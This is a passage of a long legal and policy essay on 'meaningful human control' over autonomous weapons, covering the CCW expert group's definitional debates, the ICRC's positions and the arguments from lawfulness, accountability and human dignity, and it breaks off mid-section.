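# Meaningful human control over critical functions as a legal standard, from autonomous weapons to cyber operations and human enhancement

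## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and the call for human control

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not machines, govern the decisions by which a weapon finds, chooses and attacks a target. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013, and diplomats were using it within a year. No weapons treaty in force contains it. Governments disagree about whether one should, what it would add to the existing law of war, and what would make control "meaningful".

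Governments have debated autonomous weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The treaty has 128 parties (Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026), which decide by consensus, so a few governments can block what all the others support. A CCW body, the Group of Governmental Experts, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. In September 2026 it agreed on elements for a possible instrument. In November the parties gave the group two more years without settling whether the result will be binding, the Turkish broadcaster A News reported.

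### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. After activation, sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, and the weapon strikes when the measurement fits its target profile, a general pattern that represents a type of target. The person who activated the weapon accepted this profile but did not choose the particular target that matched it.

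Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. An anti-personnel mine is autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it", the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde said in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*. The ICRC also counts close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and certain loitering munitions, as autonomous weapons. *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) defines a loitering munition as a weapon that stays over an area for a prolonged period, waits for targets to appear and destroys itself by striking one. Apart from mines, armies mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and with an operator who can step in.

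That definition is broad, which is why reports seem to contradict each other on how common these weapons are. The ICRC treats them as already in use in current conflicts. A November 2026 AFP article in Gulf News described the weapons under discussion in Geneva as not yet in widespread use, though analysts had noted that Russia used them in Ukraine and the US used them in attacks on Iran. The same month, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Public information often does not show how much a person did in a given attack, so these accounts are only rough guides.

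A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person picks its target. British forces flew the Reaper, an armed drone, in Afghanistan, and the British government told Parliament in 2012 that "all weapons employment depends upon commands from the flight crew". The autopilot may fly the aircraft, and a missile may steer itself to the vehicle that the crew has chosen, but neither makes the system autonomous by the ICRC's definition, because a person still chose the target. However, a British doctrine note of 2011 described a drone that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, and then called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) quotes both passages.

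The GGE's wording of September 2026 resembles the ICRC's but adds the verb "identify". It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, Aurel Sari objects that a test of capability may sweep in sensors and software merely because they could feed such a weapon. The Chair did intend capability to be decisive. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he recorded that neither the purpose for which a system was built nor its primary function matters. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, makes clear that a system still counts when a human operator sets the parameters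 of its targets.

### The law on attacks, on killing outside war and on new weapons

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Its rules on attacks appear in most detail in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC regards the main ones as customary law, which binds even states that never joined the Protocol. The rules impose duties on people, so a munition or its software cannot breach them. The Protocol addresses several of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

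Distinction is the duty to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective when its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Whether an object meets these conditions can change within an hour. A tank nearly always does, but a hotel does only while troops occupy it. People's status can change too. Soldiers may not be attacked once they surrender or wounds leave them defenceless, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a base. The thief loses protection if the aim is to help the enemy but not if it is profit, though the two thefts may look identical from outside. In case of doubt, the Protocol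 presumes that a person is a civilian.

Even when the target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker makes this judgement before the attack, based on what they can reasonably foresee, including indirect effects such as a hospital losing power. There is no formula, and two honest commanders can disagree. The law leaves the judgement to them and holds them responsible for it.

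Precautions are the practical steps by which attackers carry out the other two duties. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, give warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. The duty to cancel or suspend continues after the order to attack, which matters for a weapon that may spend hours in the air.

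Outside armed conflict, and in ordinary policing during one, international human rights law limits killing much more strictly. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids arbitrary killing, and the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990) allow police to kill intentionally only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. A soldier may attack enemy soldiers simply because they are enemy soldiers, even when they are asleep in barracks, but a police officer may shoot only because of what a particular person is about to do, and only if a warning, an arrest or lesser force would not prevent it. A weapon that fires on a profile probably could not meet that standard, since no pattern of heat or shape shows that someone is about to kill and that nothing milder will stop them. Human rights groups also worry that such weapons could be used to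 kill people because they match a profile, and WGCU gives the theoretical example of a swarm instructed to kill everyone in a red sweater. Human rights law continues to apply in wartime, but the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the law of armed conflict then determines which killings in the course of hostilities are arbitrary.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also places a duty on states parties long before any attack. Whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal review considers the weapon's normal or expected use, so reviewers must be able to predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC concludes that a weapon whose targeting changes through machine learning needs a new review after such a change.

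The duty to review weapons has weak points. Each state reviews its own, and Britain, for example, keeps its reviews confidential. Türkiye, which has not joined the Protocol, said on record in September 2026 that it will conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The larger limitation is that approving a weapon does not make every attack with it lawful. A munition approved because of how it performed in open desert can still be unlawful to launch over a town.

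### How the phrase arose

The British organisation Article 36 is named after that treaty article, as Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) note in *Filling the Empty Box*. The treaty article requires states to review weapons, while the organisation campaigns for legal limits on them. The organisation published *Killer Robots* on 23 April 2013, while hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, credit it with the first use of "meaningful human control".

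It was aimed at British policy. A defence minister had assured the House of Lords that weapons "will always be under human control", while under the 2011 doctrine note an attack could be legal with no person assessing the target or authorising the shot, provided the controlling system applied the law properly. The organisation replied that the minister's promise excluded nothing, because even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in the thin sense that someone has set certain parameters of its mission. It therefore specified that human control must be "meaningful".

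In the paper, meaningful control applies to individual attacks and has at least three requirements. Those who plan and carry out the attack need adequate information about the target area, why an object was suggested as a target, the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assessed the information and executed the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but control is no longer meaningful when the system goes on to make multiple attacks, each of which needs its own timely consideration.

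By May 2014, when CCW states held their first talks on autonomous weapons, "meaningful human control" was a major theme. That spring the ICRC was also introducing the term "critical functions" for the steps by which a weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target. The term usefully narrowed the debate, since a drone can take off, navigate and land by itself without raising the concerns that autonomous attacks raise. But it left open what a person should control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", so "meaningful human control" could refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or single attacks. A commander who decides when a weapon flies and returns, for example, controls the system but may have no control over what it hits.

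Austria, Brazil and Chile combined the two expressions in August 2018, when they proposed talks on a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control over critical functions". In 2019, Amoroso and Tamburrini thought the phrase owed part of its diplomatic success to its vagueness, and called the requirement "little more than an empty box".

### Two hours over twenty square kilometres

A hypothetical case helps show what a person does and does not control. A commander wants to destroy military trucks supplying an enemy position and has a loitering munition that can make one strike.

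1. Years before the operation, lawyers and engineers review the munition. They know how its sensors and software performed in tests, and under what conditions. They know nothing about this commander or this place.
2. An intelligence officer reports that army trucks are using the roads in an area of 20 square kilometres. The commander knows how old the report is, and what maps and recent images reveal about villages, farms and traffic.
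3. The staff choose a target profile (the size, shape and heat of a military truck), draw the boundary and set a limit of two hours. They know what they have entered. Whether they know what else fits it, such as a farm lorry of the same length, depends on their training and on the test data they have seen.
4. The commander orders the launch. This is the last point at which the attack needs a person. The commander now knows the kind of thing that the munition is meant to strike and the outer limits of place and time, but not which truck it will be, on which road, at what minute, or who will be standing nearby.
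5. The munition circles. Its sensors register vehicles that nobody on the staff has looked at. If there is a working data link, an operator can follow the picture and call off the attack. Without one, or under enemy jamming, no one learns anything new.
6. After 70 minutes a vehicle fits the profile and the munition dives. The match exists only as data inside the weapon, unless an operator is watching, and that operator has a few seconds to object.
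7. Afterwards the commander may learn from a reconnaissance flight, or from people on the ground, what the munition hit. Had nothing matched within two hours, it would have deactivated or destroyed itself.

A square of 20 square kilometres is about 4.5 kilometres across, and a truck at 40 kilometres an hour crosses it in roughly seven minutes. Most of the moving vehicles in the area at launch will be gone by the time of the strike, so the commander cannot have assessed the one that the munition hits, but can assess the traffic that the area is likely to see. The ICRC therefore puts the whole legal burden at step 4, where whoever activates the weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in the area and at any time in the two hours, would be lawful, taking account of changes they could reasonably foresee. For the same reason, it counts the attack as beginning at activation,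 though lawyers disagree on that point.

The weight of that burden depends on facts the commander can find out and partly choose. If the enemy drives purpose-built army trucks on a desert supply road that civilians have not used for weeks, the launch could well be lawful even on the ICRC's demanding reading. If the enemy has requisitioned ordinary trucks, each is a military objective only while in military use, and the ICRC warns that similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians could trigger the weapon. Launching when one could reasonably expect this would be an indiscriminate attack. Proportionality is also hard to judge, because the commander has to weigh the harm without knowing whether the truck will be alone on a road or beside a bus queue. The commander can do little to fulfil the precautionary duty to cancel an attack without the data link in step 5. The ICRC thinks the law may require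 the commander to use a remotely piloted drone instead where one is available and would let someone look at the truck first.

The commander's work in step 3 also does not take the munition out of the GGE's characterisation. In the Chair's reading, the weapon counts as autonomous because the system itself determines what to strike within the class "military trucks". He distinguished such a class from a specific group of targets that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If the staff had found one convoy and set the munition to strike only that convoy, it might have fallen outside the characterisation.

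## Critical functions: identifying, selecting and engaging targets

Whether the commander's loitering munition counts as autonomous depends on whether a person or the weapon identifies, selects and engages the truck. Governments have long accepted that a definition should be about these critical functions, but they have had much more trouble agreeing on what each one consists of. They also disagree about whether the definition should list two functions or three, and whether to join them with "and" or "or". These choices determine which weapons any future rules would cover.

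### What each function consists of

Engaging a target means attacking it. The ICRC's 2015 definition listed intercepting, using force against, neutralising, damaging and destroying a target. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reviewed the debates since 2014 and found that no delegation had proposed a competing meaning.

"Identify" is much less settled. Sari counted at least five meanings in the expert group's debates. In the commander's operation they would be:

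- detecting: the munition's sensors pick out an object against the background of the road;
- matching: its software finds that the object has the size, shape and heat in the target profile;
- recognising: the weapon confirms that this is the one particular truck that the commander sent it to hit;
- profiling: before the launch, the staff decide which measurements will stand for "military truck";
- classifying in law: someone concludes that this truck is a military objective.

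The munition does the detecting and matching, and the staff do the profiling. There is no recognition step, because nobody picked out a particular truck. Nobody legally classifies the individual truck either, unless the staff's earlier conclusion about army trucks in general counts.

In the narrow sense, selecting means choosing, after identification, to strike one object rather than another or none. Additional Protocol I uses the verb this way when it requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives of similar value to select the one whose attack is expected to endanger civilians least. If two trucks match the target profile and the munition can strike only one, choosing between them is selection in this sense.

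In the broad sense, selecting a target includes the searching, detecting, identifying and tracking that lead up to the choice. The ICRC adopted this sense in 2015, which is why two verbs are enough for its definition. "Select and engage" and "identify, select and engage" then cover the same weapons, unless "identify" names an additional function that a weapon must be able to perform by itself.

### The dispute over "identify"

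The group spent much of its time in 2025 on that possibility. Its first agreed conclusion, in 2019, had referred to autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target". A draft of August 2024 joined the functions with "and", and one of November 2024 used "and/or" between the first two. In May 2025 the Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, cut "identify", reasoning that selecting already includes it. Several delegations wanted the word back. Varella (2025), in *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, found that at the September session they did not all mean the same thing by it.

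The number of verbs matters because "and" requires a system to perform every listed function without human intervention. If a person performs any one of them, the system falls outside the definition, so an extra verb can narrow the definition but never widen it. If "identify" means matching an object to a target profile, adding it changes nothing, since all the weapons under discussion do that. If it means writing the profile, the definition covers almost nothing, because people write the profiles. The commander's munition would be excluded simply because the staff had entered the size, shape and heat of a truck. The ICRC warned the September session of this result.

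The word "select" creates another loophole. If selecting a target means giving final approval, a system falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon even when its operator approves whatever it proposes without properly reviewing it.

The delegations that wanted "identify" argued that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting. They feared that leaving the word out would blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons that armies already use lawfully. Some of those who wanted "and" relied on the 2019 conclusion, which, as Sari points out, says "or". In March 2026 delegations also welcomed "identify" for bringing the text closer to the principle of distinction. That argument relies on the legal sense of identifying, and hardly any weapon would meet the definition if it had to classify its targets in law.

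The ICRC proposed a compromise that would restore the verb "identify", define it as scanning an area and matching what is there against a profile, and add that a system still counts as identifying a target when a person has set the profile. France objected that an attempt to define "identify" might fail, as the attempt to define "lethality" had. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS kept the verb and the added clause but dropped the definition. The clause still conveys most of the definition's meaning, because if people can set the parameters of a target and the weapon still counts as identifying it, then identifying cannot mean setting the parameters.

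### Paragraph 25 and the Chair's reading

The characterisation that the group adopted in September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report, retains the three functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. It covers weapons and components that, operating together, can perform all three without an operator's intervention. Under subparagraph (a), a system remains covered when people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but not when those who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack have determined the specific target or specific group of targets. Under (b), a system is still covered when someone uses it in a way that kills nobody, and (c) leaves the wording open to later change.

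The United Nations transcript shows that, hours before the adoption, In den Bosch said a system's capability determines whether it meets the definition. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A ship's gun that can fire by itself therefore meets the definition even if its crew usually fires it by hand, and a manufacturer cannot exclude a munition by marketing it for surveillance. A munition that could kill also meets the definition when its user sends it against an unmanned radar.

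The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that delegations had argued over this wording in the 1 September session. Israel preferred to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage targets, because this ties the components more clearly to those functions. Britain, backed by Germany, Norway, Canada and others, wanted the text to say "can". Norway argued that subparagraph (b) could not really take effect without that word.

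The rest of the Chair's reading distinguishes between a class such as "military trucks", from which the weapon picks, and a target or formation that the people running the attack have determined. Norway's delegate had tested this distinction with examples three days earlier. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate would be a specific target, and "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road" a specific group, even if nobody had singled out each tank. Enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield would be neither, even though the operator knows who they are, because they are not together in space and time. In den Bosch's recorded explanation does not require targets to be together in this way, so governments could still disagree about a list of scattered targets.

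Brazil wanted the exclusion to depend on more than the target's identity. Suppose a commander selects a convoy at nine o'clock and the munition strikes it at half past ten, in a village street on market day. People chose the target, but they did not know the circumstances in which it would be attacked. A proposal made that week would have required people to determine the time of engagement as well as the target.

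Israel replied that what matters is who determines the target. China pointed out that since the First World War armies have had passively activated weapons, whose operators cannot know when they will go off, so the addition would bring in many weapons that are not autonomous. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. Singapore answered that an operator can anticipate circumstances but never determine them. The understanding that In den Bosch recorded three days later deals only with who determined the targets.

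### Target selection as a process

Sari argues that these debates are wrong to treat each function as something that either a person or a machine performs, because in military practice selecting a target involves many people and stages. Under NATO's doctrine for planned attacks, the alliance's council approves the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts find candidates, study them and put them on a list. Others test the intelligence behind each entry, and each target is reviewed to determine whether it is a lawful military objective. The commander ranks the remaining targets and approves a final list, and the crew must positively identify the target just before firing. The pool gets smaller at each stage. Urgent targets go through a compressed version of the same process.

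A deployed weapon performs only the last part of the targeting process. Sari thinks a weapon that performs the whole process on board is unrealistic for now, and that a weapon striking a target people have already chosen does not select anything. The weapons of interest fall between these two cases. In all of them, people have set the target category and profile, and the machine finds the individual targets that fit. Neither identification nor selection is then fully automated, even in a truly autonomous weapon. Sari would therefore drop "identify", define "select" broadly and keep the exclusion in subparagraph (a), so that the definition depends on how people and the machine divide the tasks.

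Sari also explains why "and/or" would not have closed the loophole. If the machine identifies and engages while a person selects, the person has picked the target, and subparagraph (a) excludes the system. If people identify every target and the machine approves them by preset rules, it is still firing at targets people picked.

This does not fully answer the worry about the operator who approves everything. However broadly one defines selecting, a person who presses the button has intervened, and paragraph 25 covers only systems that can operate without that intervention. The capability test helps when the user can switch off the approval requirement. If the design requires approval, the system falls outside paragraph 25, even if the operator approves everything.

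The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a set area for radar emissions, compares them with a library of enemy signals and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, the Harpy aborts its attack. Emitting an enemy air-defence signal is very nearly what makes the object a lawful target, so the machine is applying a decision that people have already made.

The SPICE-250, a guided munition, recognises targets in camera images by learned features. In standard use, the operator assigns each weapon a target. Sari imagines such a munition instead searching an area for any mobile air-defence system or artillery piece. It would have to classify objects by features that only correlate with being a launcher or a gun, rank those it found, and track the one it chose until the strike. The same hardware could therefore fall inside or outside subparagraph (a), depending on how it is used.

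The division of tasks also affects the legal duty to verify targets. Sari breaks this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal character and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. The last step requires an actual object, which the commander does not have at launch, so Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification at activation. The ICRC, by contrast, wants whoever activates the weapon to be satisfied in advance about every strike it might make, and also holds that people may not delegate legal determinations to machines. Sari argues that these positions imply that no weapon which picks its own targets could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself rejects. Sari would let machines do any part of verification that they can do to the standard the law requires of people.

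The main question is whether a well-founded belief about everything in an area can count as verifying each thing in it. It arguably can on a desert road that only army trucks use, and the two positions lead to nearly the same result there. It cannot on a road with mixed traffic, where the ICRC would not allow the launch but Sari might, if the machine were good enough and no better means were feasible.

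### Who does what in six cases

| System | What people do | What the machine does | Under paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | Choose where to lay it and arm it | Explodes when someone steps on it | Outside by common understanding |
| Fire-and-forget missile aimed at one tank | Identify and select the tank | Homes in on the tank and strikes it | Outside |
| Air-defence gun in automatic mode | Set the kinds of target and switch the gun on | Searches, detects, assesses threats, tracks and fires | Inside |
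| Loitering munition sent against "military trucks" | Set the profile, the area and the time limit | Detects, matches, chooses and strikes | Inside |
| The same munition sent against one convoy that the staff have found | Identify and select the convoy | Finds the convoy again and strikes | Probably outside |
| Decision-support system | Approve a target and order the attack | Detects, matches and recommends | Outside |

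Mines are the oddest case because they fit the ICRC's definition. Sari denies that a mine selects a target, because it only reacts, without searching or comparing. The expert group has left mines to the CCW's protocol on mines, which the United States called a sound legal framework in a 2025 paper. But a pressure plate arguably uses a very crude target profile, since it matches a weight against a threshold. A mine that distinguished tanks from lorries by their magnetic fields would work much like the Harpy. Mines fall outside the category of autonomous weapons more because governments treat them that way than because the verbs "identify", "select" and "engage" exclude them.

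In March 2026, delegations worried that the draft would also cover fire-and-forget missiles. Subparagraph (a) excludes the ordinary case, in which a soldier selects a tank and the missile follows it. Missiles that lock on only after launch are also excluded, as long as the operator has a particular tank in mind and expects the missile to find it. If the operator widens the search area until the missile may attack any tank within it, the missile in effect becomes a small loitering munition. The draft does not specify the point at which this happens.

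Phalanx, the American radar-guided gun that protects ships, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. Once its crew has switched it to automatic, it operates without human input until the target is destroyed. Britain argued in 2018 that such a gun detects targets within parameters set by its controller but does not select them by its own reasoning. That argument is hard to sustain on the Chair's reading, because the crew determines a class of objects, roughly those moving fast towards the ship, and the gun determines which objects in that class to shoot.

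Decision-support systems identify targets in the matching sense and may also rank them, but they do not engage them. Habsora, an Israeli system, reportedly checks whether a suspect's telephone is at a particular address and then alerts an analyst, so at least one human decision comes between the software and the strike. The August 2024 draft included systems that support the identification, selection or engagement of a target, but the November draft dropped those words.

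The exclusion applies even when the human decision is a formality, as it reportedly has been in some recent operations. It would no longer apply if an army connected the software to a launcher that could fire without human approval, because paragraph 25 covers weapons and components operating together.

### Defining weapons by function

The three verbs of paragraph 25 are not tied to any technology. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting for the November conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the characterisation was meant to stand the test of time. A definition based on technology would struggle to do that, and it would sort weapons badly even today. The Harpy needs only a library of radar signals, so a definition that required machine learning could exclude it. The same definition could include a drone that uses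 a neural network to steer towards a target its pilot has chosen. The commander's problem is that nobody looked at the truck before the strike, whether a simple heat threshold or a trained network found it.

Several delegations objected that a functional test also covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades, often in places without civilians and without much controversy. They used this to argue for "and" and for "identify" in the definition. The usual reply, which France and others gave in 2025, is that a definition only determines which weapons the later rules apply to and does not itself ban any.

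The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains two limits that the draft report lacked: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A Phalanx firing at missiles and a Harpy attacking military radars would satisfy both limits. The commander's munition would satisfy them on a road with purpose-built army trucks, but not if the enemy were using requisitioned farm lorries. The ICRC therefore asks for a broad definition, keeps its restrictions separate, and urges governments not to narrow paragraph 25.

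Governments agreed on the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system before they knew what would follow from it. A state that accepts that its ship's gun meets the definition therefore cannot yet tell what testing or limits on use it is also accepting. This helps explain why Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the paragraph containing the definition is descriptive.

The alternatives are worse, however. A test of purpose would depend largely on what the owner or manufacturer declares. A test as demanding as Britain's in 2018, which required a weapon to detect and select targets by its own reasoning, would cover hardly any weapon in service. Once governments know what the rules are, a later instrument could instead exempt particular systems, such as guns that fire only at incoming missiles. The December 2025 draft expressly left room for excluding certain types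 of system.

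## Why human control is demanded: lawful attacks, responsibility and dignity

The characterisation that governments adopted in September 2026 defines a class of weapons but not what is wrong with them. The older rules on weapons do not cover this either, because they mostly concern a weapon's effects, and an autonomous drone may carry the same warhead as a piloted one and strike just as accurately. Lawyers who speak of protecting "the human person" add a question about process, namely who or what decided that someone should die.

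The law strongly protects civilians, wounded or surrendering fighters and people who face the police against being killed, but it gives very little protection to fighters who can still fight. Soldiers on the attacking side also have rights, which become an issue when a device connects their brains to a weapon. An argument for human control may help only one of these groups. For example, a machine that never hit a civilian would meet every objection made on civilians' behalf without making enemy soldiers any safer.

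### Whether machines can make the legal assessments

The most familiar argument for human control is about obeying the law of war:

1. An attack is lawful only if it meets the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.
2. Whether it meets them often depends on context and on what people intend, which no sensor measures directly.
3. Machines cannot judge context and intentions well enough.
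4. So if no person judges them, some attacks will be unlawful.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defends the second and third premises. Fighters today often wear no uniform, so a soldier has to tell them from civilians by how they behave. Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine without emotions or cultural knowledge could interpret such behaviour, or that engineers could prepare it to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in situations they had not foreseen.

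The third premise is a claim about technology that could stop being true. When Human Rights Watch first called for a ban in 2012, the military-law specialists Schmitt and Thurnher replied in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that some well-designed systems might endanger civilians less than other weapons do. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) goes further, arguing that the critics compare machines with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and never acts out of fear or rage. Decades of psychological research suggest that no soldier is like this, especially in combat.

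Heller therefore proposes a comparative test. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it shows that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller expects that machines may pass this test in the air and at sea in the near future, but perhaps never in dense cities. Heller also disputes the second premise. The law mostly relies on visible signs, such as a uniform, a tank, raised hands or a white flag. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. The law seldom requires soldiers to read minds, because people are bad at it.

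Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that developers build and test these systems on limited data, some of it synthetic or unsuitable. The lawyer Marta Bo adds in the same exchange that an accuracy rate measured on one sample may not hold in new circumstances, and that there are few statistics on soldiers' targeting errors to compare it with. Heller answers that training cannot prepare soldiers for every situation either, and that no exercise can expose them to a realistic fear of death.

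Heller's test seems the right one for lawfulness, but it is harder to pass than it sounds, because a good average can hide a high error rate for some groups. Human Rights Watch describes an experiment with a model of the kind a weapon might use. The model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards, and more data only made it more confident. An early test of three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs found error rates of at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but above 34 per cent for darker-skinned women in two of the programs. A weapon with such a pattern of errors could make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still be far more dangerous than soldiers to some civilians.

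Visible signs also do little to help judge proportionality. The military value of destroying a truck on a given day depends on the commander's plans, which the truck's appearance doesn't reveal. Heller accepts that some decisions need human judgement, giving the example of two boys playing with toy guns. So the argument holds only for some targets and places, and for fewer of them as machines improve.

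### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Even if machines one day follow the law better than soldiers do, it may be unclear who is responsible when one breaks it. Human rights law gives victims a right to a remedy, which includes prosecution of the gravest violations. A criminal conviction normally requires a guilty state of mind. Commanders are also liable for their subordinates' crimes, but only if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. Human Rights Watch argues that an operator could not foresee a truly unpredictable strike, and that nobody can punish a machine.

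Programmers and manufacturers are no easier to hold to account, because they do not control where an army sends the weapon. The philosopher Robert Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. US law also largely shields defence contractors from civil suits when the government approved precise specifications or when the harm arose in combat. If all this is right, there could be an unlawful killing for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, concluded in 2013 that a weapon is unethical and unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for what it does.

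Mauri, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Palermo, tests this claim against each kind of responsibility and finds the gap much smaller than campaigners suggest. Ordinary criminal law would apply, for example, if the staff in the commander's operation had known that families were fleeing in similar trucks and launched the munition anyway. If nobody was culpable, Mauri thinks that nobody should go to prison and that the victims need reparation.

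Victims can look to the state, which is generally responsible for its breaches of international law without proof of fault. A state might plead force majeure, arguing that an irresistible or unforeseen event made it materially impossible to comply. This defence fails if the state's own conduct helped to cause the event, and Mauri argues that choosing to deploy a weapon prone to malfunction would count as such conduct. Tribunals have rarely accepted the plea, and it cannot excuse a breach of the most fundamental rules. A treaty could settle the remaining doubt. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed strict liability for what she calls "war torts", and a 1971 space law convention provides a precedent by making a state absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground.

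A state's duty to pay does not replace punishment, however, and victims often cannot enforce it. Individuals cannot sue before the International Court of Justice, and foreign states usually enjoy immunity in national courts. Mauri rightly replies that victims of any weapon face these obstacles. Learning systems add a newer one, because investigators may be unable to find out why the system struck what it did, and without that they cannot tell an accident from recklessness. Having a person press a button does not solve this. If that person had three seconds and only the machine's recommendation to go on, it would hardly be fair to blame them. It would help more to have logs that investigators can read and an officer who understood the weapon and chose to use it in that place.

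Mauri concludes that human control over every attack is only one of several ways to secure responsibility, which leads to a distinction between two purposes of control. Control as a means of assigning responsibility matters when something has gone wrong, and Mauri compares it to pathology. Control as a way of preserving human deliberation matters whenever a weapon may take a life, even lawfully, and Mauri places it in the physiology of these weapons. Since other means can secure responsibility, anyone who wants a person to decide on each use of lethal force needs to defend deliberation for its own sake.

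### Dignity and "death by algorithm"

The usual defence of deliberation appeals to human dignity:

1. Every person, including an enemy soldier, has a worth that does not depend on being useful or harmless.
2. A killing respects that worth only if someone who understands what a death means has decided on it.
3. An autonomous weapon understands nothing of the kind and fires because a measurement fits a profile.
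4. So it violates the dignity of the people it kills, even if they are lawful targets and it makes no mistakes.

Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons in Armed Conflict and the Right to a Dignified Life*, called this "death by algorithm" and stressed that the victims have no one on the other side whose humanity they could appeal to. Human Rights Watch adds that developers reduce people to data long before any attack, when no particular life is at stake, and that no one considers the victim's life when the attack comes.

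One objection is that killing people with artillery shells does not respect their dignity either. An artillery crew firing at a map square never considers the individuals inside it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If the second premise requires someone to think about each victim, much of modern warfare fails that requirement, even without autonomous weapons. The people who programmed and launched an autonomous weapon also made decisions, and it is not clear why these should count for less than a gunner's. Heller adds that if machines would kill fewer civilians, insisting on human killers means accepting additional civilian deaths for the sake of a principle.

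Defenders can answer that the artillery crew at least chose the place and the moment, and could have held fire. Mines are a less helpful example for either side, because most states banned anti-personnel mines mainly for killing civilians long after the fighting ends. I think the dignity argument cannot plausibly require individual attention to every victim, but it can object to a machine that classifies people. When a weapon fires on the shape and heat of a human body, those measurements are enough to trigger the killing, and nothing else about the person can make a difference. The objection is much weaker against the commander's munition, because its target profile describes a truck and the driver dies much as the victim of a shell does. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people follows roughly this distinction.

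### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey* (*Columbia Human Rights Law Review*), Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) try to say more exactly what a machine lacks. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do. Their case rests on the undisputed point that this law permits attacks on lawful targets but never orders them, so a soldier may always choose not to shoot.

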